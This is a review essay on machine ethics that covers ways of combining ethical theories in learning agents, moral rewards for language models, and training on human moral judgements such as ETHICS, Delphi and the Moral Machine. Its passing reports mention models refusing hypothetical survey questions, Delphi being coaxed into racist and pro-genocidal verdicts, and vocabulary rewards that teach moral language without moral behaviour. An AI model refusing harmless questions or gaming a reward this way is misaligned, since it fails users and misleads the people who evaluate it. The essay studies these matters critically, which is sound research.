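Philosophers writing about moral uncertainty had mostly ignored the fact that real decisions come in sequences. In another of Ecoffet and Lehman's grid worlds, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. The lie is morally neutral under the utilitarian theory and wrong under the duty-based theory, though much less wrong than pushing.

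When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories' scores with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, the agent often lied to the guard but then did not push the man. This is worse than doing nothing under the duty-based theory and no better under the utilitarian one. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so the utilitarian estimate for lying included the lives that pushing would save. But the theories voted again at the next step, and the utilitarian vote for pushing often lost.

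The remedy was to learn from the next action that the combined vote produces. After that change, the agent rarely lied without pushing, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the remaining cases to slightly unstable training. A car with the original fault might pull out to pass a cyclist, then stop passing halfway because the vote had turned against it.

All these experiments used tiny grids, and each result comes from a single training run. The results are better evidence of how the methods can fail than of how often they would fail on a road.

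### Small beliefs, rankings and merged opinions

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) examines theories with very large scores, using the example of a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains a collapsed person. The robot puts the chance that four residents are still in the left-hand room at 50%. The utilitarian scores are −1 for going left and −2 for going right. The duty-based scores are −10,000 for going left, which would abandon somebody in plain danger, and −1,000 for going right. Even with a belief of 0.99 in utilitarianism, expected choice-worthiness is −100.99 for going left and −11.98 for going right, so the robot follows the duty-based theory and goes right, despite a belief of only 0.01 in that theory.

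Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism and prove that expected choice-worthiness is always vulnerable to it. A new theory's scores can be large enough to determine the choice, however small the belief in that theory. Their alternatives include discarding the most extreme scores before averaging and choosing the action with the highest median score. The median is immune to fanaticism, but it lets any theory with more than half the belief determine the choice regardless of the stakes, as in a single round of Nash voting.

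Variance voting would also reduce the large scores, but Szabo and colleagues doubt that designers can simply rescale them. Some theories hold that more is at stake than others do. For example, international law forbids torture whatever the consequences, and a method that gives this prohibition only the weight of an ordinary preference changes it.

A designer can rank moral norms instead of weighing them against each other. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, built 98 trolley-style environments in which agents should follow norms in strict order. In one, pushing kills one person, switching kills three and doing nothing kills five. If "don't personally harm anyone" ranks above "minimise deaths", the first norm gets a weight of 200 and the second a weight of 1, and the best choice is to switch. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents trained only to reach their goal scored 0.413 in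 this environment, slightly worse than random moves at 0.467. Agents whose reward included a penalty for breaking norms scored 0.931. So an agent can learn a ranking reasonably well once somebody has settled it. Rosen and colleagues admit that a strict ranking cannot represent two norms of equal force. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses a weaker ordering of theories, which allows ties.

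Other researchers have used language models to score cases under each theory. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained separate models on examples labelled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, adjusted the models' scores for differences in spread, and combined them by expected choice-worthiness. The combination agreed with ordinary moral judgements in 82.3% of cases, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models. The improvement may just come from averaging out the models' random mistakes. Crowdworkers supplied the labels, and for utilitarianism they considered only the well-being of the person described. The test measured agreement with people, which is how one would assess a model trained to imitate human judgement.

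Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, had a language model judge actions from five moral perspectives and merged the judgments into a reward. In one test, a simulated car had to avoid collisions while picking up grandmothers trapped in traffic. The car trained on the merged reward made more rescues than one trained on simulated human feedback, but it crashed more often than one trained only to avoid collisions. Oddly, the consequentialist perspective on its own produced fewer rescues than the others, so the model may not represent the theories accurately. The merging method was designed to handle faulty sensors and gives less weight to perspectives that conflict with the rest, even though a theory that disagrees with the others could be the correct one.

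Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an agent's degrees of belief in ethical theories should vary with the situation. A robot with little computing power predicts distant consequences badly, so it should rely less on utilitarian scores that depend on them. But if the robot adjusts its beliefs separately for each action, an action that every theory prefers can lose. Suppose the utilitarian theory scores action A at 10 and action B at 9, and the duty-based theory scores them at 2 and 1, so both favour A. If the robot distrusts the utilitarian prediction for A and weights A's two scores at 0.1 and 0.9, A gets 2.8. If it weights B's scores equally, B gets 5 and wins. Szabo and Modgil consider such reversals a statistical paradox and not necessarily a fault. In this example, though, A loses only because the duty-based theory uses smaller numbers, so the method still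 faces the problem of comparing scales.

### Leaving the choice to the user

*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) describes Genet, a format for storing theories in a small file that a machine can read. Genet doesn't combine the theories, and it involves no training. The first of its three layers defines what any theory must specify, such as its principles and whose interests count. The second contains standard theories, and the third holds the version that a particular person, family or business has chosen. A separate reasoning program would then apply that version.

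They worked through three cases by hand. In the first, a train company can divert a runaway train from five people towards one. In the second, Mia, an injured alcoholic who is already drunk, tells her care robot to bring another drink. In the third, a smart home detects that the family's teenage daughter is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there.

| Chosen theory | Divert the train? | Serve Mia? | Whom should the home tell? |
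|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | No | The police |
| Egoism | Yes | No | The parents |
| Kantianism | No | Yes | The police |
| Divine command | No | Either | The police |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The Kantian robot serves Mia because refusing would override her choice, but Kant condemned drunkenness. The table still shows that the choice of theory can change what the same machine does.

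In Genet, the user chooses between the theories beforehand, so the machine doesn't need degrees of belief in them or a common scale for comparing them. If the principles within a theory conflict, the machine reports this to the user. That may suit a household assistant, but there is no time to consult the user when a car is about to hit someone. The user's choice also affects people who had no part in it, such as a cyclist in front of a car whose owner chose egoism.

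### Where the numbers come from

Critics can fairly call the degrees of belief arbitrary. Ecoffet and Lehman would let designers use their own beliefs or survey the people affected. Takeshita and colleagues gave their three theories equal weight because a survey of philosophers found roughly equal support for each. But popularity is weak evidence of truth, and equal weights depend on how the theories are counted. Splitting deontology into two versions raises its share from a third to a half. If theories are only strategies for different circumstances, as Kanwal and colleagues hold, there is no single correct theory for the beliefs to be about.

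Small differences in belief can also change the decision. If k is 5 in the trolley example, the agent diverts the trolley when its belief in utilitarianism is 0.6 but not when it is 0.55. Nobody could justify choosing one of these figures over the other.

However, a designer who uses only one theory has in effect given it a belief of 1, which is even harder to defend. Designers can also check how much the exact figure matters. Ecoffet and Lehman's networks take the degrees of belief as an input, so designers can change them without retraining. If a decision stays the same for every belief between 0.3 and 0.7, it does not depend on a precise figure within that range, but a decision that changes is worth examining more closely.

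The exchange rate between theories is harder to deal with. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking experts what an uncertain agent should do in various situations and working out a common scale from their answers. People's judgements about cases would then determine k, which brings the method closer to imitation.

### Compromises that no theory recommends

When the agent switches the trolley towards two people, a utilitarian will say it should have pushed the man, and a deontologist will say it should have done nothing. If either theory is correct, the agent has acted wrongly.

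This can still be reasonable. Suppose a doctor knows that one of two drugs will cure a patient and the other will kill, but not which. A third drug would certainly bring partial relief. The doctor should give the third drug, even knowing it is not the best one. In the same way, if ten people are on the main track and the agent believes equally in both theories, switching scores highest in Ecoffet and Lehman's table, at −1.5, compared with −2.5 for pushing and −5 for doing nothing.

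The comparison works only if wrongness comes in degrees. A strict Kantian who thinks killing is forbidden will not accept a smaller violation as a partial success. A constraint would represent this view more faithfully than a score. But a constraint applies whatever the other theories recommend, so a theory given little credence could again override all the others.

A compromise is also hard to explain to the people it harms. An injured cyclist would probably not be satisfied to learn that the car had followed a weighted average of several theories. Takeshita and colleagues hoped that showing each theory's verdict alongside the combined one would serve as an explanation, but the three doctoral students in philosophy they asked all thought that the system would not help an expert to deliberate, because it gave no reasons.

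## Teaching language models to decide by a chosen theory

Most of the agents described so far moved around small grids. A language model, which learns to continue text from an enormous number of examples, can take as input a situation described in ordinary words. Developers usually shape such a model's values by fine-tuning it (training it further) on people's ratings of its answers. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, object that this method leaves the values implicit, which makes the result hard to inspect or control. They prefer to write a moral principle as a reward and train the model with it.

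### Moral rewards in games

They first tried this with simple learning agents in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023). One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Whatever the other player does, a player earns one point more by defecting than by cooperating, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

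The agents played 10,000 rounds. A selfish agent learned from its own points, while the others learned from moral rewards:

- The utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both players' points.
- The deontological agent loses 5 if it defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets 0.
- The equality agent gets 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), where a and b are the two players' points.
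- The kindness agent gets 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.
- A mixed agent's reward averages equality and kindness, with kindness scaled down to a maximum of 1.

Tennant and colleagues class the last three as virtue ethics. The table gives the rewards for each outcome, assuming the opponent cooperated in the previous round.

| Agent | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
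|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The equality reward is the same whether both players do well or both do badly. All the moral agents could learn to cooperate fully if they explored enough, but Tennant and colleagues report that the equality agent was the least efficient learner. The kindness agent is rewarded even for cooperating with a player who exploits it every time, and few virtue ethicists would call that kindness. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) studied larger groups and found that certain moral agents steered selfish ones towards cooperation.

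*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) applies the method to Gemma 2, a small Google language model with two billion parameters. The payoffs were slightly different. Players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the other player 0. The prompt showed the payoffs and the previous moves, and labelled the options "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not rely on text about the prisoner's dilemma from its training data. The prompt also included an instruction to score as many points as possible, so the purely moral rewards trained the model to pursue a different goal from the one in the prompt.

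The opponent played tit for tat, copying whatever the model had done in the round before. Each reward had roughly the intended effect:

| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect |
| −3 for defecting against a cooperator | Almost never to defect against a cooperator |
| Both players' points | To cooperate |
| Its own points, with the −3 penalty | To defect about half the time, but to avoid defecting against a cooperator |

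The penalty in the last row worked because defecting never gains more than one point in this game. Like any penalty, it would fail if the gain were large enough. Models trained to be selfish for the first half of their training partly unlearned that selfishness when the researchers switched to a moral reward.

The more informative tests used four other games and new names for the actions. The deontological model followed its rule in all of them. The utilitarian model kept cooperating almost regardless of the payoffs, even in a game where two defectors get 4 points each and two cooperators get 1. A utilitarian would want both players to defect in that game, because the total would be 8 instead of 2. Cooperating had always produced the larger total during training, so training had not taught the model the difference between "maximise the total" and "cooperate". The car that learned to wait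 because of the double yellow lines made the same kind of mistake.

Some of what the models learned had nothing to do with morality. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model looked moral because it kept choosing the word that had meant "defect" and now meant "cooperate". Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. In an everyday version, where the model could clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to do it alone, its choices were closer to random but still leaned in the direction of the training.

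Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on clear numerical payoffs, and in some cases on a fixed list of actions. No ready-made payoff table exists for a car coming up behind a cyclist. They also accept that turning a moral theory into a simple reward simplifies it, but point out that the theories already simplify human life.

### What if everyone did the same?

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, took their objective from economics. *Homo economicus* cares only about its own payoff. *Homo moralis*, which the economists Alger and Weibull defined in 2013, also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Its utility is

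u = (1 − κ)A + κB

where A is the payoff the agent expects, given what it believes the other player will do, and B is the payoff it would get if the other player acted in the same way. The weight κ (kappa) is at least 0 and less than 1. At κ = 0 the agent is purely selfish.

Take Gemma's payoffs, and suppose the agent believes there is a 30% chance that the other player will cooperate.

| Action | A | B | u if κ = 0 | u if κ = 0.2 | u if κ = 0.5 |
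|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.32 | 1.95 |
| Defect | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The agent cooperates once κ is above one third. But if the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 4 to 10, defecting scores 2.35 at κ = 0.5, and the agent defects. Lu and colleagues describe the moral part as Kantian, but a Kantian would not accept that a large enough gain makes defecting right. Kant's test also doesn't depend on how much the agent itself would earn if everyone acted alike.

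Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one with κ = 0 and the other with κ = 0.5. Each copy learned from 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The examples showed the steps to the best choice, which a program calculated from the formula, so no human had to judge which choice was moral. The formula also required beliefs about the other player, which Lu and colleagues took from how often people had cooperated in an earlier experiment.

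Without this training, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and its choices hardly changed with the payoffs. Prompting it to be selfish or moral did not make it consistent. Two of OpenAI's small reasoning models almost never cooperated in this game, although nobody had trained them on a selfish utility function.

To measure the effect of the training, Lu and colleagues estimated the value of κ that best fitted each model's choices in three games. It was 0.05 for the original GPT-4o and 0.41 for the moral agent, fairly close to the intended 0.5. But the moral agent's choices, like the original GPT-4o's, also implied a strong dislike of getting more than the other player, which the formula doesn't include.

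The selfish agent's estimated κ was 0.17 when it should have been 0, and some of its choices were plainly not selfish:

- It always cooperated when it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting would have paid better given its own stated beliefs. Lu and colleagues suspect that this came from the training examples, many of which had cooperation as the best first move.
- In a game where one player can entrust money to another, it gave some back 55% of the time, although keeping everything paid more.
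- In a game about dividing 100 points, it refused every offer of 15, although refusing left it with 10.

### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues then asked the agents questions from Bonnefon and colleagues' 2016 survey about self-driving cars. They had to explain that the scenarios were hypothetical, because the models often refused to answer otherwise. In one scenario, a car must either swerve and kill its passenger or stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. The original GPT-4o and both fine-tuned agents called swerving the moral choice every time, as did about three quarters of the people surveyed, so this question can't be used to measure the effect of the training.

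In a second scenario, there were 20 pedestrians in the road, and the respondent imagined riding with either a relative or a coworker. The respondent rated from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to buy each of two cars, one that saves as many lives as possible and one that always protects its passengers.

| Respondent | Life-saving car, with relative | Life-saving car, with coworker | Protective car, with relative | Protective car, with coworker |
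|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | about 37 | 46 | 41 |
| Original GPT-4o | 66 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
| Selfish agent | 20 | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral agent | 66 | 67 | 7 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues take the moral agent's steady answers as a sign that it treats relatives and coworkers alike. But the original model's answers about the life-saving car already differed by less than six points, so the training did little to make them steadier. The selfish agent was supposed to be riding in the car, so it should have wanted the protective one, but it showed almost no interest in buying it. None of the models answered like people, who mostly approved of life-saving cars but preferred to buy protective ones. These survey answers also may not predict how a model would behave if it controlled a car.

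In the last test, two copies of an agent set prices for competing firms. The price would be 1.47 if each firm maximised its own profit in a single round, and 1.93 if they colluded fully. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, all the agents charged more than 1.47, but the moral agents charged the least. When the instructions encouraged competition, the moral agents often charged less than 1.47. Lu and colleagues conclude that moral preferences may encourage competition.

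The formula implies the opposite, so *homo moralis* would not have chosen the moral agents' low prices. A firm choosing the price that would earn it the most if both firms charged it would choose 1.93, the collusive price. With κ = 0.5, the formula gives a price of about 1.71 for a single round, well above the selfish price. Customers might welcome the moral agents' low prices, but the formula does not account for customers' interests.

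### MoralReason

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a model on written dilemmas instead of games. They started with 680 scenarios from an existing collection. Each scenario had two possible actions, and human annotators had disagreed about which was better. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, reasoned through every scenario as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, and chose an action each time.

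In 509 of the scenarios, or about 75%, all three theories favoured the same action. In one, a police officer faces an armed man who is threatening to kill his partner and ignoring orders to drop the weapon. Claude concluded under each theory that the officer should shoot. This agreement somewhat supports the claim that rival theories mostly agree, especially since the scenarios were hard cases. But the judgments came from a language model, which may have mixed the theories together.

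An and Du set those scenarios aside, because they could not show which theory a model was following. Of the 171 that remained, they used 119 for training and 50 for testing. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, three separate times, once for each theory. Its reward had two parts:

1. For the decision, the model got 3 points if it chose the action that Claude had picked for the theory and −1 if it chose the other. An unclear answer got −3.
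2. For the reasoning, it got 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2.

A wrong decision with many of the right words therefore scored 1, while a correct decision with none of them scored 3. An and Du argue that this prevents the model from learning to talk like a utilitarian without deciding like one. However, the second part of the score rewards vocabulary, and a model can write "greatest good" without working out which action produces it. The training algorithm compared four responses to the same scenario and reinforced those that scored above average. If all four clearly chose the same action, only their vocabulary could make their scores differ. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) suspects that rewarding moral reasoning can teach small models moral language without moral behaviour. Singh also found that moral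 rewards reduced a larger model's accuracy on a test of moral judgement from 78.0% to 66.5%.

### Reading the alignment score

An and Du measured success with an alignment score. For each theory f, they first calculated s_f, the share of the actions favoured by the theory that the model chose. They then compared the three shares using a formula called softmax:

score_f = exp(s_f/τ) / [exp(s_u/τ) + exp(s_d/τ) + exp(s_v/τ)]

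Here u, d and v stand for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, exp is the exponential function, and τ (tau) is a positive constant. The three scores add up to 1. The table gives the scores on the test scenarios.

| Training | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Deontological | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

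The score measures how much more the model favours one theory than the others, so 0.964 does not mean that 96.4% of its choices are correct. Suppose one model follows the utilitarian labels in 70% of the scenarios and each of the other two theories' labels in 30%, while a second model follows the utilitarian labels in 85% and each of the others in 45%. The second model is much better at choosing the utilitarian action, but both get the same utilitarian score because the gap is 40 percentage points in each case.

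The score also depends heavily on τ. With gaps of 40 percentage points, as in this example, the utilitarian score is 0.96 if τ is 0.1 but 0.79 if τ is 0.2. The published scores imply that τ was less than about 0.24, because a larger value would require a gap of more than 100 percentage points between the utilitarian and deontological shares. At values of τ below this limit, the deontologically trained model can have followed deontological labels at most about 21 percentage points more often than utilitarian ones, despite its score of 0.657.

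The scores are also somewhat inflated because An and Du reported each model's best score during training, measured on the same 50 test scenarios. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then declined. A fairer test would choose the stopping point using one set of scenarios and report the score on another.

Training for virtue ethics lowered the model's virtue score from 0.586. That starting score left plenty of room for improvement, which counts against An and Du's suggestion that the training failed because the model already favoured virtue ethics. Perhaps the virtue labels followed no pattern that the model could learn from 119 examples. That would fit McDowell's view that no formula captures what a virtuous person sees in a situation.

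Despite these reservations, the utilitarian result is a real change in behaviour. The test prompt mentioned no theory and the scenarios were new, so the model had learned something from the training examples that carried over, though it is less clear that it had learned utilitarianism.

### Whose utilitarianism?

In one of An and Du's scenarios, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. Claude's utilitarian verdict was to kill him, while its deontological and virtue verdicts were to refuse. Many utilitarians would reject killing him, because a rule protecting wounded soldiers saves lives on both sides, and an army that breaks it gives the enemy a reason to do the same. The utilitarian label reflects a simple version of the theory that counts only immediate consequences, and a model rewarded for matching such labels will learn that version.

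The model therefore learned to approximate Claude's labels, which themselves approximate each theory. As with a machine that copies fallible human judgements, its rate of agreement with the labels would not show how often it gives the correct utilitarian answer. The alignment score does not measure even that rate.

Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a formula to generate their labels. But a formula can label only situations with numerical payoffs, and someone would have to estimate those for the case of the wounded soldier. An and Du could instead ask moral philosophers to label the scenarios. Utilitarian philosophers would probably disagree about the soldier too, so the designers would have to decide whose judgement to use, just as they would if they trained the model to match ordinary people.

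## Training on human judgements instead of a theory

Designers who cannot agree on an ethical theory can instead train a machine on people's moral judgements. They have tried this with ordinary books and news reports, examples people wrote for the purpose, survey answers about car crashes, and choices between pairs of outcomes. Each time, they had to decide whose judgements to collect and how much time to give those people to think.

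### From old books to paid examples

The cheapest source is text that people have already written. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, used a program that turns each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. To score an action such as killing people, they compared the question "Should I kill people?" with two possible answers:

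score = similarity to "Yes, you should" − similarity to "No, you should not"

They averaged the score over ten questions, including "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". Killing time scored higher than killing mosquitoes, and killing people scored lowest. For 100 verbs, the scores had a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match) with a separate measure of each verb's association with pleasant or unpleasant words. Both measures come from text, so their agreement does not show that either one matches people's moral judgements. Some of the scores clearly don't match them, since "torture prisoners" was among the 25 best actions, "pursue the truth" was among the 25 worst, and eating animal products scored slightly lower than harming people.

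Schramowski and colleagues also retrained the program on books from 1510 to 1899, on news from 1987 to 2009, and on religious texts together with the constitutions of 193 countries, and the scores changed with the text. The designer's choice of texts therefore determines which morality the program learns, and sixteenth-century books represent only the few people whose words reached print. In *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), the same group reported that a better language model gave more accurate scores, but a better model trained on the same books would still reproduce the same writers' opinions.

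Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, paid people to write examples instead. Their dataset, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a model has to determine whether the narrator of a short story did something clearly wrong. In the well-being part, it has to pick which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it, such as biting into a sour apple or into a capsule of laundry detergent.

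Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear cases, so they had other workers relabel the examples and threw out any the workers disagreed on. They took the longer stories from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The paid writers came from the United States, Canada and Britain. When people in India labelled the commonsense examples, they gave the same answers 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute some of the remaining 6.1% to cultural disagreement, although part of it may be carelessness.

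The best model in "Aligning AI With Shared Human Values" (2020) averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on a harder one, compared with 24.2% for random guessing. The scores were low partly because, in three of the five parts, a model earned credit only if it got a whole group of related examples right. Models sometimes made strange mistakes. One rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident.

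Removing the hard cases also left the models unable to recognise such cases reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 stories that had split the forum's voters and tested whether the models were less confident about these than about the clear ones. Given one story of each kind, the best model would identify the contentious one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A car with the same weakness might be as confident about passing a cyclist on a narrow road, where experts disagree, as about stopping at a red light.

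*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS, has about 78,000 examples. Before it appeared, a much larger project had used ETHICS as training material.

### Delphi and its critics

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined ETHICS with four other collections into a set of 1.7 million judgements and trained a language model on it. A user of the resulting system, Delphi, types in a situation and gets a short verdict. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples it had not seen, it matched the human label 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI without this training, matched it 60.2% of the time.

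The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and the institute added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but called $15 billion wasteful. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi's makers were unhappy with how it handled illegal acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

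These failures are compatible with the 92.8% because the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples, while visitors to the website could type anything.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to Delphi's data and to the idea behind the system. Much of the data came from the Reddit forum that Hendrycks and colleagues had used. In the collections that recorded workers' backgrounds, the workers were overwhelmingly white and American. Some of the verdicts weren't moral ones. For example, Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy, which is health advice.

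Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a description of people's judgements, not a claim about what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that a program whose output is "It's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its makers intended. They also reject the idea that averaging many opinions brings a machine closer to the truth. The statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the average guess in a contest to judge an ox's weight was very nearly right, but moral judgements can't be checked the way a weight can. An average also keeps any prejudice that most people share, such as the prejudice against Roma people in parts of Europe. Moral views improve through argument, and nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it to account.

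The makers of a website could answer the first complaint by rewording the verdict as "Most of the Americans we asked would call this wrong". Rewording doesn't help with a car, which must either pass the cyclist or wait. If the car acts on a prediction of what people would say, its makers have adopted those people's opinion as the standard. Researchers soon used Delphi to guide actions too. In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues mention a project that used it to steer reinforcement learners in text-based games towards social norms.

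The complaint about argument seems weaker, because developers can publish the labels, let people challenge them, and retrain the machine when a challenge succeeds. This is slow, but so is changing a traffic law. Talat and colleagues would rather have machines that are safe without moral reasoning, as a seat belt is. That proposal has the difficulty Formosa and Ryan raised about relying on safety alone, since a car sometimes has to put one person's safety before another's.

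### The Moral Machine

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put that choice to the public. Their website, the Moral Machine, describes a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which is about to kill one of two groups. The visitor decides whether it should stay on course or swerve. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) reports that the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than three million people in over 180 countries by October 2017. People preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, according to the summary in *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026).

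This is far more data than any laboratory could gather, but it comes only from people who chose to visit the site. Sivill also worries that the website resembles a game. Some players may have been bored, or may not have known that researchers would use their answers. Others doubt that designers can learn much about driving from crash dilemmas.

The survey's main successors were programs that predict people's answers. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) describes one that gives each person a set of weights for features such as being young, being a passenger or crossing the road legally. The program adds up the weights of everyone in each group and converts the difference between the totals into a probability for each answer. It assumes that individuals' weights cluster around their country's average in a bell curve, so it can estimate someone's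 values from only a few answers. Sivill used a version of this program to predict people's choices in a driving simulator, and 82% of the predictions were correct.

Wiedeman and colleagues trained a neural network that doesn't assume a bell curve, and it predicted better when simulated people's weights followed some other pattern. The simulated choices came from the same adding-up formula, so the experiment can't show whether real people add up weights in this way. Better prediction also doesn't settle which country's average designers should use, or whether a car's values should change when it crosses a border.

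### Four seconds or one

A survey doesn't put people in the position of a driver who is about to crash. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) argue that moral decisions depend so much on context that a car should match what people decide in the same situation. They cite an experiment on a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people is to push a stranger off a bridge. About 10% of people approved of pushing the stranger when they read a description, but up to 70% pushed in virtual reality.

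Sütfeld and colleagues put 105 people, most of them students or visitors to a philosophy conference, in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Two obstacles appeared, one in each lane, and the driver pressed a key to choose which to hit. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Drivers had four seconds to decide in some trials and one second in others.

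A model that gave each obstacle a single number, its "value of life", correctly predicted 91.6% of the four-second choices. A boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, which implies that drivers would save the boy about 65% of the time. But a cruder model that gave one value to all single humans, another to all animals and a third to all objects did almost as well, at 91.2%. Many of the choices must have been easy, since few people hesitate between a person and an object, so the high accuracy is weak evidence that either model can predict harder choices between people.

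With one second to decide, accuracy fell to 80.8%. When one lane was empty, drivers hit the only obstacle in 12.0% of fast trials, compared with 2.8% of slow ones. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that people are badly equipped to make moral decisions quickly and that an algorithm may do better. This conclusion fits awkwardly with their argument that cars should match the decisions people make in the same context, because they also say real crashes usually allow less than a second to decide.

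Keeling (2017), in a published commentary on the study, mainly criticises its use of snap judgements, and also raises the is–ought objection. The people who design a car's software have time to reach an informed moral view, which nobody expects of a driver in the middle of a crash. Keeling argues that they should start from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism. Even if the car later learns from experience, a theory that philosophers have long examined still seems a better starting point than snap judgements.

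Sütfeld and colleagues (2018), in their *Response*, point out that the fast and slow choices followed similar patterns, and that the drivers agreed too closely for the slow choices to be arbitrary. This doesn't really answer the objection, since people who share a reflex will also agree. They reply more convincingly that philosophers have not settled which theory is best, and that the theories don't supply the numbers a car needs. Utilitarianism might also require a car to hit a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the first is more likely to survive, and this would punish people for wearing helmets.

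Sütfeld and colleagues add that they never meant cars to copy people unreflectively. Designers could take the initial values from people's choices, then change them or remove a factor such as age to comply with the law or with a moral theory. Here they concede a good deal to Keeling, because designers would need something other than the drivers' choices to decide which of those choices to keep. Their reply also leaves open why the initial values should come from people who had four seconds to think when designers could give them an hour.

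How researchers present a case may affect people's judgements as much as the time they allow. For crash dilemmas, *How does the method change what we measure?* found that virtual reality and written descriptions led to broadly the same decisions. Cecchini and colleagues got a very different result for ordinary driving. They showed 457 professional ethicists traffic scenes as text or video, and varied the driver's character, whether the driver broke a traffic rule, and whether there was a collision.

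| Average rating by ethicists | Driver follows the rule | Driver breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 3.79 | 5.17 |
| Video | 4.94 | 3.28 |

The ethicists who read about the scenes rated rule-breaking as more acceptable than rule-following, and those who watched the scenes did the opposite. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the driver. A car trained on the written answers might learn to cross double yellow lines where a car trained on the video answers would not, even though both sets of answers came from experts who could take as long as they wanted.

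The same study offers some support for the view that rival theories agree about everyday cases. The ethicists' ratings did not depend detectably on whether they favoured virtue ethics, deontology or consequentialism. The study could have missed a small difference, but it would probably have detected a large one.

### How a reward model is trained

People often find it easier to say which of two actions is better than to give either one a mark. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, turns such choices into a reward. It usually works as follows:

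1. People look at pairs of options, A and B, and choose the better one in each pair.
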